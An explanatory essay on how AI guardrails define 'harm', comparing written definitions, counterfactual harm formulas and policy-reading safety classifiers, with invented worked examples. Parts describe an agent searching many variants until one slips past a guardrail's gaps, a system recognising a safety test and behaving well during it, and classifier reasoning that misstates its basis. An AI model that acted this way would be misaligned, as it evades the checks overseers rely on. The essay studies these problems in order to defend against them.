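# Defining Harm for an AI Guardrail: Written Definitions or the Model's Own Concept

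## What an AI guardrail is asked, and who fixes the meaning of "harm"

An AI guardrail examines an AI system's answers before they reach a user, and its actions before they take effect, and blocks any that look too dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) classes guardrails as a form of "AI control", which constrains a system from outside, while alignment tries to build the right values into the system itself. Control matters most where alignment is incomplete, because a guardrail can stop a bad action by a system whose values nobody has verified.

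Some guardrails are small classifiers trained on labelled examples to flag particular kinds of output. Others are large language models that review another model's work. A guardrail can also use a predictive model to estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. Such an estimate requires a settled meaning of "harm". The designers can write a precise definition, or use the ordinary word and rely on the meaning the model has learned.

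A guardrail makes forecasts of this kind for each proposal as it arises, in context, whereas developers run safety tests before release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes such tests as spot checks. A test that finds bad behaviour gives a reason to act, but a clean result is weaker evidence, since the testers may have missed the dangerous case, or the system may have recognised the test and behaved well during it.

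### How the check works

Suppose an AI agent (a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal) is about to run a program, send an email or change the setting on a pump. The agent submits the proposed action to the guardrail, along with the context: the task, the events so far, the people whom the action may affect. The guardrail then puts a harm query to the predictive model: if this action goes ahead in this context, how probable is harm? Write H for the harmful event, a statement that will turn out either true or false. The model returns a conditional probability, and the guardrail blocks the action if

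P(H | action, context) > C

where C is the rejection threshold. With C at 5%, an action with an estimated 4% chance of harm goes ahead and one with 6% does not. After a block, the agent might do nothing, hand the decision to a person, or give way to a simpler system that stays within narrower bounds.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the procedure's estimate with a cautious upper bound, and a later version compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. All these variants need a value for C and a meaning for H. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio calls the threshold a normative choice. He says society decides how much risk to accept, and the answer may depend on the kind of harm.

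H is also a normative choice, though a less visible one. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives sample questions for a guardrail. One asks whether steering left will avoid a collision between a vehicle and a child crossing the road, and another asks, "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" Witnesses who agreed on every event could settle the first question but still disagree about the second.

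Both questions come from work on Scientist AI, which Bengio is developing at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. Its central component is the Predictor, a model that takes a statement in natural language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with a probability of 0.05. The Predictor is meant to be non-agentic. Its training rewards good explanations of a fixed body of data and never rewards the effects of its answers, so it should acquire no goals of its own. The training data also distinguish "someone said X", which LawZero calls a communication act, from "X is true", which is expressed in a separate form called factual syntax. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built. Because the Predictor accepts any natural-language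 statement about the world, its designers could ask it about "harm" without defining the word.

LawZero also gives a toy example of the guardrail. A user asks how probable it is that certain steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor's estimate is 55%. The guardrail then obtains a second estimate, the probability that showing the user this figure will lead to an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. That probability is 30%, far too high for a deadly toxin, so the guardrail withholds the 55% figure. Hardly anyone would dispute which outcomes should be marked as harmful in this example, but most of the difficulty lies in cases where people would disagree about that.

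### Writing a definition or deferring to the model

A written definition states in the harm query itself, in explicit and operational terms, which outcomes count as harm, such as "a customer needs hospital treatment within 30 days". The alternative, deference, leaves "harm" undefined in the query, so the model's learned concept of harm determines what the word means. The learned concept is whatever training has led the model to treat as the word's meaning, whether or not anyone intended it.

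A written definition has the advantage that outsiders can read it, object to it, and use it to check the guardrail's forecasts against what happened. If a guardrail gave each of a hundred approved actions a 1% chance of putting a customer in hospital, and ten of them did, outsiders can tell that the forecasts were bad without a theory of harm. Forecasts of undefined "harm" are harder to score because the scorers must first agree on which outcomes were harmful.

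The argument against written definitions of harm is that they are incomplete. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that it appears impossible to state formally the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every possible case. They compare the task to drafting a law without loopholes when the people subject to it have every reason to look for them. A capable system makes the problem worse because the computation it uses for planning can amplify a small ambiguity in its instructions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio likewise calls it "essentially impossible" to write a formula that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise in matters involving people and society. He proposes instead to ask about harm in natural language and let the model's estimate reflect any ambiguity. If a statement about harm has several readings, the estimate should move away from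 0 and 1, and the guardrail will probably reject the action.

This argument is strongest against mathematical formulas and weaker against plain-language definitions, which can be deliberately vague in places. It also doesn't show that the learned concept is better. A careful reader can find a gap in a written definition more easily than one in a learned concept, which is stored in the model's parameters.

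The two options also overlap, because the model uses its own concepts to apply a written definition. The definition "the action caused an injury", for example, does not specify whether a raised level of lead in the blood is an injury if the person has no symptoms, or whether an action caused an illness that it merely brought forward by a year. To return a number, the predictive model has to resolve such questions with its learned concepts of "injury" and "cause". The designers can define those words as well, but the new definitions will contain further words that the model must interpret.

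The regress stops if the designers define harm as something a computer can check without interpretation, such as the number of entries with a certain code in a hospital database. But H is then a fact about the database, which omits a sick customer who stays at home, and an action that disrupts record-keeping lowers the count without protecting anyone. Any definition that stays close to what people care about will rely on the model's interpretation at some point. Bengio proposes treating a natural-language safety specification as a distribution over formal interpretations, which suits a long definition as well as the single word "harm". A definition changes how widely those interpretations vary, since people largely agree about who "needs hospital treatment" but agree much less about what counts as "harm".

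### Two tests for a meaning of harm

One test of any way of fixing the meaning of "harm" is whether it still works under distribution shift, when the situations in use differ from those the system was trained on or designed for. For a harm query, the shift can take at least three forms.

Written definitions and a model's learned concept of harm differ most plainly in how they handle a new kind of outcome. A definition covers the injuries its writers had in mind and any others that happen to fit the wording. A learned concept might extend to an unfamiliar injury as a doctor's would, or it might not, and its performance on familiar injuries does not settle which.

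The usage of "harm" can also change. People may begin to call higher water bills a harm to customers, and a model trained on newer text may then give the word a wider meaning than the one its designers tested. A written definition partly protects against this, but its terms depend on institutions that also change. If hospitals start to treat mild poisoning at home, fewer customers will "need hospital treatment" even if just as many fall ill.

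The last form comes from selection. An agent that submits many proposals, or learns from past rejections, will end up with proposals that pass, some of them because the guardrail is wrong about them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in a thousand, and that its errors are independent. An agent that tries a thousand harmful variants of a plan then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as harmful shortcuts are useful and the guardrail removes only the ones it can detect. If the guardrail uses a written definition, the search finds injuries that fall just outside the wording, such as one that takes 31 days to appear, and if it uses a learned concept, the search finds cases where the concept doesn't match the injury.

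In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio accepts this danger and says a fully adversarial contest is hopeless because no guardrail is perfect. He offers two remedies. First, the model can estimate how reliable its own answer is, so that the guardrail can reject a proposal when the answer is unreliable. Second, developers can train the agent and the guardrail together, and keep the agent from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain. The second remedy only works for someone who controls both systems. Neither obviously helps if the model is confident about the wrong meaning of "harm".

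The other test is whether the meaning of "harm" follows what is harmful or only what people call harmful. Models learn mostly from text, which records what people chose to write. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model that learns to continue text would become more likely to assert it. If the training data record each instance as a communication act, the model learns more about the people who write such things and need not change its estimate of the planet's shape. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, a quantity the model never observes but infers because it helps explain what the model does observe. Bengio and colleagues treat any statement X in the training text the same way, with the truth of X as one possible cause of someone having written it, alongside others such as the author's intentions.

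Rewriting "people say this additive is harmful" in factual syntax makes it a question about the additive, but does not settle what "harmful" means. A model might use the word for things that injure people, or for the kinds of things that people condemn. Under either meaning the statement is factually true or false, and in most familiar cases both meanings give the same answer. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the general point that competence with language does not guarantee that a statement in factual syntax has its intended meaning, and they offer a theory of why training should produce that meaning. The two meanings of "harmful" are easier to tell apart for bodily harm than for harms such as humiliation, where what people say is part of the injury.

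### An invented example: four changes at a water utility

The following case is invented, and so are all its figures. A water utility uses an AI agent to propose changes to its treatment process, and a guardrail blocks any proposal whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 5%. The agent proposes four changes:

- a cheaper treatment that makes old pipes leach lead slowly into the water;
- a new additive that damages the kidneys over many years, an effect that nobody has described;
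- a harmless additive that the public widely fears;
- an acutely toxic process that everyone calls safe.

The table gives the estimated probability of harm and the resulting verdict under three meanings of the word. The written definition is "a customer needs hospital treatment within 30 days".

| Proposed change | (a) Written definition | (b) Learned concept that follows talk | (c) Learned concept that follows injury |
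|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lead leaching | 0.1%, allowed | 60%, blocked | 60%, blocked |
| Additive with undescribed kidney damage | 0.1%, allowed | 1%, allowed | 30%, blocked |
| Harmless but feared additive | 0.1%, allowed | 40%, blocked | 0.1%, allowed |
| Toxic process that everyone calls safe | 20%, blocked | 1%, allowed | 20%, blocked |

The written definition misses the lead and the kidney additive, because both do their damage long after the 30 days end. It correctly classifies the feared additive and the toxic process, which the public is wrong about, because whether someone is treated in hospital doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the water. The concept that follows what people say is right only about the lead, which everyone knows is dangerous.

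Changing the threshold C cannot correct these errors, because they come from the meaning of H. Under the written definition, the two slow poisons and the harmless additive all score 0.1%, so any value of C low enough to stop the poisons also stops the harmless additive. Under the concept that follows talk, the harmless additive scores forty times higher than either the kidney additive or the toxic process.

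The designers could rewrite the definition to cover the lead and the kidney additive by extending the period from 30 days to 30 years and replacing "needs hospital treatment" with "suffers lasting damage to an organ". But the model would then have much more to interpret, and nobody could score a 30-year forecast in time to correct the guardrail.

If the model gives equal weight to all three meanings of "harm", the averages are about 40% for the lead, 10% for the kidney additive, 13% for the feared additive and 14% for the toxic process. The guardrail then blocks all four changes, including the one that would have done no harm. If the model hedges only between the written definition and the concept that follows how people talk, the kidney additive averages about 0.6% and the guardrail allows it. Hedging protects customers from that additive only if the model already gives some weight to the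 right meaning.

Concept (c) gives the right verdict in every row because the example stipulates that it does. Nobody can simply order a model that has (c), and it is hard to tell whether a given model has (b) or (c). The two concepts give the same number for the lead, and most of the cases that designers would naturally use as tests resemble the lead, in that experts have identified the danger and the public has heard of it. The feared additive and the toxic process are more informative, but to use them as tests, someone must already know the truth about them, and that person has probably published it. A model that merely followed what experts say, rather than what the public says, would therefore pass these tests too.

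The kidney additive case would separate what experts say from actual injury, but until someone describes the damage, testers have no correct answer to grade the model against. They could approximate such a case by training a model only on text from before a past hazard was discovered, then asking it about that hazard. They would need to train a separate model for each cut-off date and make sure the training data contained no later text.

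## Harm as a formula: the counterfactual definition

A mathematical formula is the most explicit written definition a harm query could contain. Bengio doubts that anyone can write one for matters involving people and society. Two groups of researchers have tried, and both started from an idea in moral philosophy.

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg harms the pedestrian because the leg would be whole without the collision. The account doesn't need a list of injuries, so it can cover damage that nobody has described yet, like the kidney damage from the water utility's additive.

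The counterfactual definition seems to give the wrong answer in some cases. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses one from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and the definition implies that it did him no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In another case, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the definition counts Batman's decision as a harm, though most people would say that he merely failed to benefit Robin.

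The choice of baseline is also a problem, because "without the act" doesn't specify what would have happened instead. A patient whose surgeon does a mediocre job may be worse off than after a competent operation but better off than after no operation. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it.

### A formula for counterfactual harm

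Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the philosophical account into a quantity that a computer can calculate. The harm done by an action, once its outcome is known, is

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y*. The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the action the agent took, and ā is the default action, which serves as the baseline.
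- x is the context, meaning the relevant facts that the action cannot influence.
- y is the outcome that followed, and y* is an outcome that might have followed the default action.
- M is a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes and from random background factors.
- Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced for the same person with the same background factors.
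- U is the utility function, which scores how good an action and its outcome are for the person affected.

The probability P is conditional on what happened to this patient, so the formula estimates how the same patient would have fared under the default. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the default would have been better. Cases in which it would have been worse count separately as benefit and do not cancel the harm. The expected harm of an action, calculated in advance, is the average of h over the possible outcomes.

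Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Their causal model gives each patient three independent hidden traits: a 50% chance of being robust enough to recover untreated, a 40% chance of resistance to treatment 1, and a 20% chance of a fatal allergy to treatment 2.

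A patient on treatment 1 dies only if he is both resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient on treatment 2 dies if he is allergic, also with probability 0.2. The survival rate is 80% on either treatment, but the harms differ. Let utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. Expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived untreated. For treatment 1 it is zero, since everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. For treatment 2 it is the probability of being both allergic and robust, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

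Suppose a guardrail uses a C of 5% and defines H as "the patient dies". Both treatments score 20%, so the guardrail blocks both and leaves the patient untreated, with a 50% chance of death. If H is instead "the patient dies and would have lived untreated", the guardrail allows treatment 1 and blocks treatment 2.

This advantage depends on knowing the causal model. A clinical trial can show that 50% of untreated patients survive and 80% of patients on each treatment do, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The trial results would be the same whether treatment 2 harms nobody, because everyone with the allergy would have died of the disease anyway, or harms 20% of patients, because everyone with the allergy would have survived untreated. When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm, which here is the smaller of the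 untreated survival rate and the treated death rate. That bound is 20% for both treatments, so a guardrail relying on it would again block both.

The formula can be useful in practice when the model is reliable. Richens and colleagues applied it to a dose-response model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. Compared with the dose that gave the largest expected improvement, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

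### The theorem on distribution shift

The same gap between trial results and causes underlies a theorem about distribution shift. An objective is "factual" if its score depends only on actions and the outcomes that follow them, not on what would have happened otherwise. Expected survival and a reward learned from human ratings of actions and outcomes are both factual. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

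Richens and colleagues prove that, for any factual objective, some shift in how outcomes depend on actions can make maximising that objective lead to strictly harmful choices, even after retraining in the new environment. The theorem assumes that in some context the person's utility is "outcome dependent" for the default action and at least two others, meaning that the best outcome of each of these actions is better than the worst outcome of each of the others. It also assumes a fixed utility function and no hidden common causes of actions and outcomes.

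A variant of the medical example shows why the theorem holds. An agent must choose between drugs A and B, each with an 80% survival rate. Drug A harms 10% of patients. In one world drug B harms 20%, and in another it harms nobody, because the patients who die after taking it would have died anyway. The outcome statistics are identical in the two worlds, so a factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both. Whichever drug it favours is the more harmful one in one of the two worlds. If it is indifferent, a policy that maximises it may still pick the more harmful drug.

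The theorem is about agents that maximise an objective. A guardrail only vetoes proposals, but it can have a weaker version of the same problem. If it uses only outcome statistics, it gives drug B the same verdict in both worlds, and with C at 5% one of those verdicts is wrong by the counterfactual standard. A learned concept of harm has the same defect if it is just a score for actions and outcomes, but a model that reasons about what would otherwise have happened can avoid it.

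The theorem does not show that the damaging shift is likely, or make the counterfactual formula safe to use. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected utility minus a penalty for expected harm never makes a strictly harmful choice in any environment. This result requires the agent to calculate harm with the causal model that is correct after the shift. The formula still means the same thing after the shift, but the agent's estimate of harm may be wrong. The theorem also does not cover injuries that the utility function leaves out or changes in how people use the word "harm".

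### A rival formula

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, d, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. On their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome's utility is below d and taking that action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" is a technical term here. To test whether an action caused an outcome, we imagine an alternative action, hold some other facts as they actually were, and see whether the outcome changes. In the Batman case, we remove the heart attack but keep the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, which was true because he was already dead. Batman then survives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. In the golf clubs case, the definition gives the intended result, that Robin was not harmed, if his default utility is that of having no clubs.

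*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) extends the definition to measure how much harm an action causes. The harm relative to one alternative is how far the actual utility falls below the default utility d or the alternative's utility, whichever is lower. The harm of the action is the largest such shortfall across the alternatives. In the medical example, the paper takes being cured as the default. Treatment 2 then harms every patient it kills, 20% of the total, including those the disease would have killed later. Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% of its patients die and 80% of those would have survived on treatment 2.

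The table compares these results with those of Richens and colleagues. The 46% for withholding treatment follows from the rival method, though neither paper reports it. Half of untreated patients die, and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those who die.

| Option | Deaths | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm compared with every alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
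| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

With C at 5%, the rival formula leaves a guardrail with a fixed threshold no acceptable option, not even doing nothing. It also makes the harm of a treatment depend on which other treatments are available. If treatment 2 did not exist, treatment 1 would harm nobody, because the patients counted as harmed by it would have died untreated.

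Beckers and colleagues have a good objection to using no treatment as the default, which is that a hospital that treats nobody would then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo, and that a drug that is less effective than another for some patients is less beneficial for them, not harmful. Comparing a drug with a placebo is a legitimate way to judge whether it is dangerous, and comparing it with other drugs is a legitimate way to judge whether a doctor chose well.

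Each side also offers counterexamples to the other's definition. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who leaves a drowning soldier in the river, where an enemy sharpshooter kills him. Had the officer attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. Under the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because one may hold fixed the fact that the other sharpshooter did not fire. Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm, which seems right. But their basic formula fails in the Batman case, and they repair it by counting only effects along selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the answer by choosing the paths.

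A guardrail must also answer quickly. Deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general under the rival definition, although Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough to check exhaustively. Richens and colleagues reply that the aripiprazole model is already a problem because its doses and outcomes vary continuously.

### What the formulas leave to be supplied

Both formulas require someone to supply a causal model, a default and a utility function. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* does not choose between the two definitions, so a designer who adopted its guardrail would have to choose one and supply all three inputs.

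The causal model includes a list of the available options, so it is not a purely factual input. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model contains two options, hitting the fence or having a worse collision. Under that model, the swerve harmed Bob but was justified. Bob's model adds a third option, alerting him in time for him to steer clear. Under his model, the car harmed him in a stricter sense, because a better result was available. The formula traces their disagreement to the list of options but doesn't resolve it.

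The result also depends on whose causal model the calculation uses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI agent's internal model and derives bounds on what an observer can infer about it from the agent's behaviour. An agent with a mistaken model could expect no harm from an action that injures someone, and a guardrail's predictive model could be wrong in the same way.

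Choosing the default involves much of the moral judgment. Beckers and colleagues note that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but arguably not in European countries where nobody expects one, though the causal structure is the same. They also treat disputes over euthanasia as disagreements about the right default, and regard this flexibility as a strength. For a guardrail, someone must choose the default before the first query. If the water utility's default is to leave the treatment unchanged, then doing so always scores zero for harm, even if the present process is slowly poisoning customers.

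*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for AI agents, includes inaction and missed opportunities in its category of "functional and opportunity harm". That seems to count Batman's keeping the golf clubs as a harm, but an agent, unlike Batman, usually has a job to do. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction with a shop clerk who fails to hand over clubs that the customer has paid for. The clerk's default is to deliver the clubs, so keeping them is harmful.

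The utility function determines which losses count. Engineers in system safety have traditionally worked to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure to widen the scope for AI to include systemic harms, which AI systems can reinforce and reproduce. Neither formula favours the narrow or the wide scope, and each tracks actual injury only if its utility function does. If designers estimate utility from what people say about outcomes, the formula will repeat the public's mistakes, including its fear of the harmless additive.

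*SEAM* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate computers, shows how a formal definition can leave this input to human judgment. Write I for the user's instruction and o₁ to oₙ for the screens the agent sees. Each task must satisfy

harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

The danger thus becomes apparent only when the agent combines information from different pages. For example, one page might mention an allergy, another an ingredient, and a third the connection between them. The formula specifies exactly how the harm is distributed across screens, but an action counts as harmful if a careful human reader would judge it harmful to the person it is for. That may be enough for these tasks, since two annotators, working blind on 36 sampled rules, declined to carry out the harmful versions as asked in all 144 judgments.

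### Optimising against an incomplete definition

Whether an omission from the designers' utility function matters depends on how hard an agent searches for actions that exploit it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world that has L attributes, each of which a person values. The agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute reduces another.

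In their example, a content-recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers give the system an objective with only the first two, which are easier to measure. For illustration, suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being. Maximising the stated objective raises revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. The stated objective more than triples, from 4 to 14.1, but true utility falls from 16 to 14.1. A balanced allocation of 5 each would have given a true utility of 20.

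Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They also give the exact condition under which the loss has no limit, which is that for any level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that gains in some attributes cannot make up for unlimited losses in another. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising any incomplete objective pushes true utility below any given level.

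A guardrail's definition of harm limits the agent rather than setting its goal, but similar pressure arises when the goal competes with something the definition omits. The goal of the water utility's agent is cheaper treatment. Protection against lead costs money and the 30-day definition gives it no weight, so the agent has a reason to cut it and the guardrail does not block the cut. If an omitted attribute has no connection with cost, the agent has no reason to reduce it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, since the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

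One remedy is to revise the objective as the agent works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who can periodically update the objective may gain from the agent's work even under adversarial assumptions. Economists have long studied the same difficulty in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward to writing a contract that the parties deliberately leave incomplete, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

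### Is a complete definition impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no amount of revision could finish the job. The claim is that a complete specification of harm is impossible for any system where the meaning of harm comes from outside the specification. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether a case is harmful, and S the specification. The entropy of O measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information between O and S measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

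information(O; S) < entropy(O)

so some uncertainty about harm always remains.

The inequality holds whenever the specification doesn't fully determine the truth, but a specification can fully determine a truth that comes from an external source. When a clerk writes down the result of someone else's fair coin toss, the toss is external to the record, yet the record removes the whole bit of uncertainty. To get the strict inequality, Young must assume that the specification lacks some information about harm, which is very nearly the conclusion. The assumption is plausible, but its support comes from cases like the slow poisons, not from information theory.

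Even if the theorem is right, we can infer little from it about how well a guardrail would work. A specification that is wrong about a random 1% of cases can leave as little as 0.08 bits of uncertainty per case. Such a specification is incomplete by Young's standard but might be excellent in practice, especially if most of its errors are false alarms. The theorem is also no reason to prefer deference to the model's own concept of harm, because S can be that learned concept instead of a written specification. If harm is external to a written specification, it is also external to the model's parameters.

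Young proposes measuring the uncertainty in "harm" by how much people disagree about it. *PluriHarms*, a benchmark built around contested cases, collected 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people and found that traits such as education and experience of toxicity help explain systematic differences between raters. But disagreement measures uncertainty about what people call harmful. Everyone wrongly calls the water utility's toxic process safe, so by this measure there is no uncertainty about it. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes responding to incompleteness by adding physical limits on what a system can do, which hold whatever state its software is in.

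Bengio and colleagues make the more modest objection that a foolproof specification might have to list every unacceptable behaviour. That would make a complete specification impractical but not logically impossible, and a definition could still cover many cases with a general rule, as the counterfactual formula does.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. This would hold even with a perfect definition of harm, because the difficulty is in predicting what a program will do. A guardrail can still block any action whose consequences it cannot work out, though it will then block some harmless actions too.

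*The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the weakness of specifications to closure, meaning that they stay fixed after their designers finish them. It does not claim that specifications are useless. This account fits the optimisation results better than the claim that no specification can work, because an agent has time to find the gaps in a definition that never changes.

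## Safety classifiers that read a written policy

Some safety classifiers take a written policy with each piece of content and judge the content against that policy. Users can change the policy at any time without retraining the classifier. If the water utility had such a guardrail, its designers could add lead poisoning to the definition of harm and apply the new definition to the next proposal. Of the systems in practical use, these classifiers are the closest to a harm query that contains a written definition. Researchers can also use them to test whether a model applies the definition it is given or its own learned concept of harm.

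### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

The older kind of safety classifier has fixed categories of harm. Developers collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe under a policy, and train a model to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier never receives the policy itself. It infers the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the policy requires retraining it. In effect, it has a learned concept of harm, but a narrow one shaped by its developers' labels.

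Meta's first Llama Guard, from 2023, was a classifier of this type, with categories such as violence and self-harm. Later classifiers have taken two approaches. *RePolicy* (2026), which tests 19 existing systems, lists Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard among those with predefined categories, and DynaGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 among those that apply criteria the user supplies. According to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), one reason to let users supply the criteria is that built-in definitions tend to be vague and the organisations relying on them cannot change them.

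OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, judges content against whatever written policy it is given. Anyone can download it in two sizes, 20b and 120b (roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters). The content may be a user's message, an AI system's reply or a whole conversation, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a tool that places the policy in the system message, where a model's standing instructions go, and asks for a reply ending in VIOLATION or SAFE. The policy need not concern harm in the usual sense. OpenAI's examples include a games forum that wants to find posts about cheating. OpenAI also publishes ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals.

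The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. A model can earn that reward by applying the policy, but where the policy agrees with common opinion, it can also earn it by relying on what it already treats as harmful.

Developers can read the model's reasoning to help them understand how it reached a verdict, but this does not prove that the model based the verdict on the policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the user supplied.

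OpenAI has found that gpt-oss-safeguard, though more flexible, can still do worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels, and that reasoning over a policy is slow and takes a lot of computation. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. In some recent launches, safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total computation. Fixed categories also had an advantage on familiar harms in *BELLS-O* (2026), where Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, detected more harmful exchanges than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in ten of eleven categories. That comparison covers only detection rates, though, and a strict setting would normally raise more false alarms.

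### Tests with new policies and new domains

According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), most earlier benchmarks trained and tested classifiers under a single definition of harm. They therefore could not show what happens when the definition changes.

OpenAI's internal evaluation gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the two gpt-oss models underlying gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 32%. Accuracy on each policy may be much higher than these scores. If each test contained ten policies and errors were independent, a score of 46% would correspond to about 93% accuracy per policy, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.

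The gain of 12 to 14 points over the original models suggests that training models to apply policies helps. It doesn't show that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a definition unlike those it trained on, because OpenAI doesn't say how far the test policies differed from the training ones. The evaluation also doesn't compare results for the same content under different policies.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, tested unfamiliar policies more directly, using rules that no general list of harms would include, such as a ban on discounts or a 60-day limit on returns. They cite Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies, each with a simulated conversation that follows or breaks it. They trained their DynaGuard models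 on this material and ordinary safety data. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training set.

Hoover and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that are real violations) with recall (the share of violations that the classifier flags). DynaGuard-8B scored 73.1% and GPT-4o-mini 70.1%. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1%, although the researchers had added the policy to its prompt as an extra category of unsafe content. It averaged 72.1% across six standard safety benchmarks, so the problem was specific to the unfamiliar policies. Adding a definition to the prompt evidently does little if the model has not learned to use one.

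Hoover and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, on different material to separate the effects of the training data. The table gives its F1 scores on WildGuard, a conventional test of harmful responses, and on DynaBench.

| Training data | WildGuard (familiar harms) | DynaBench (unseen policies) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety examples only | 79.6% | 33.3% |
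| Custom policies only | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Equal mixture of the two | 77.2% | 66.7% |

Policy training helped a good deal with familiar harms even though it included no standard safety categories, while safety training barely helped with unseen policies. This is a reason to train a guardrail on many definitions, rather than one good one, if its definition may change.

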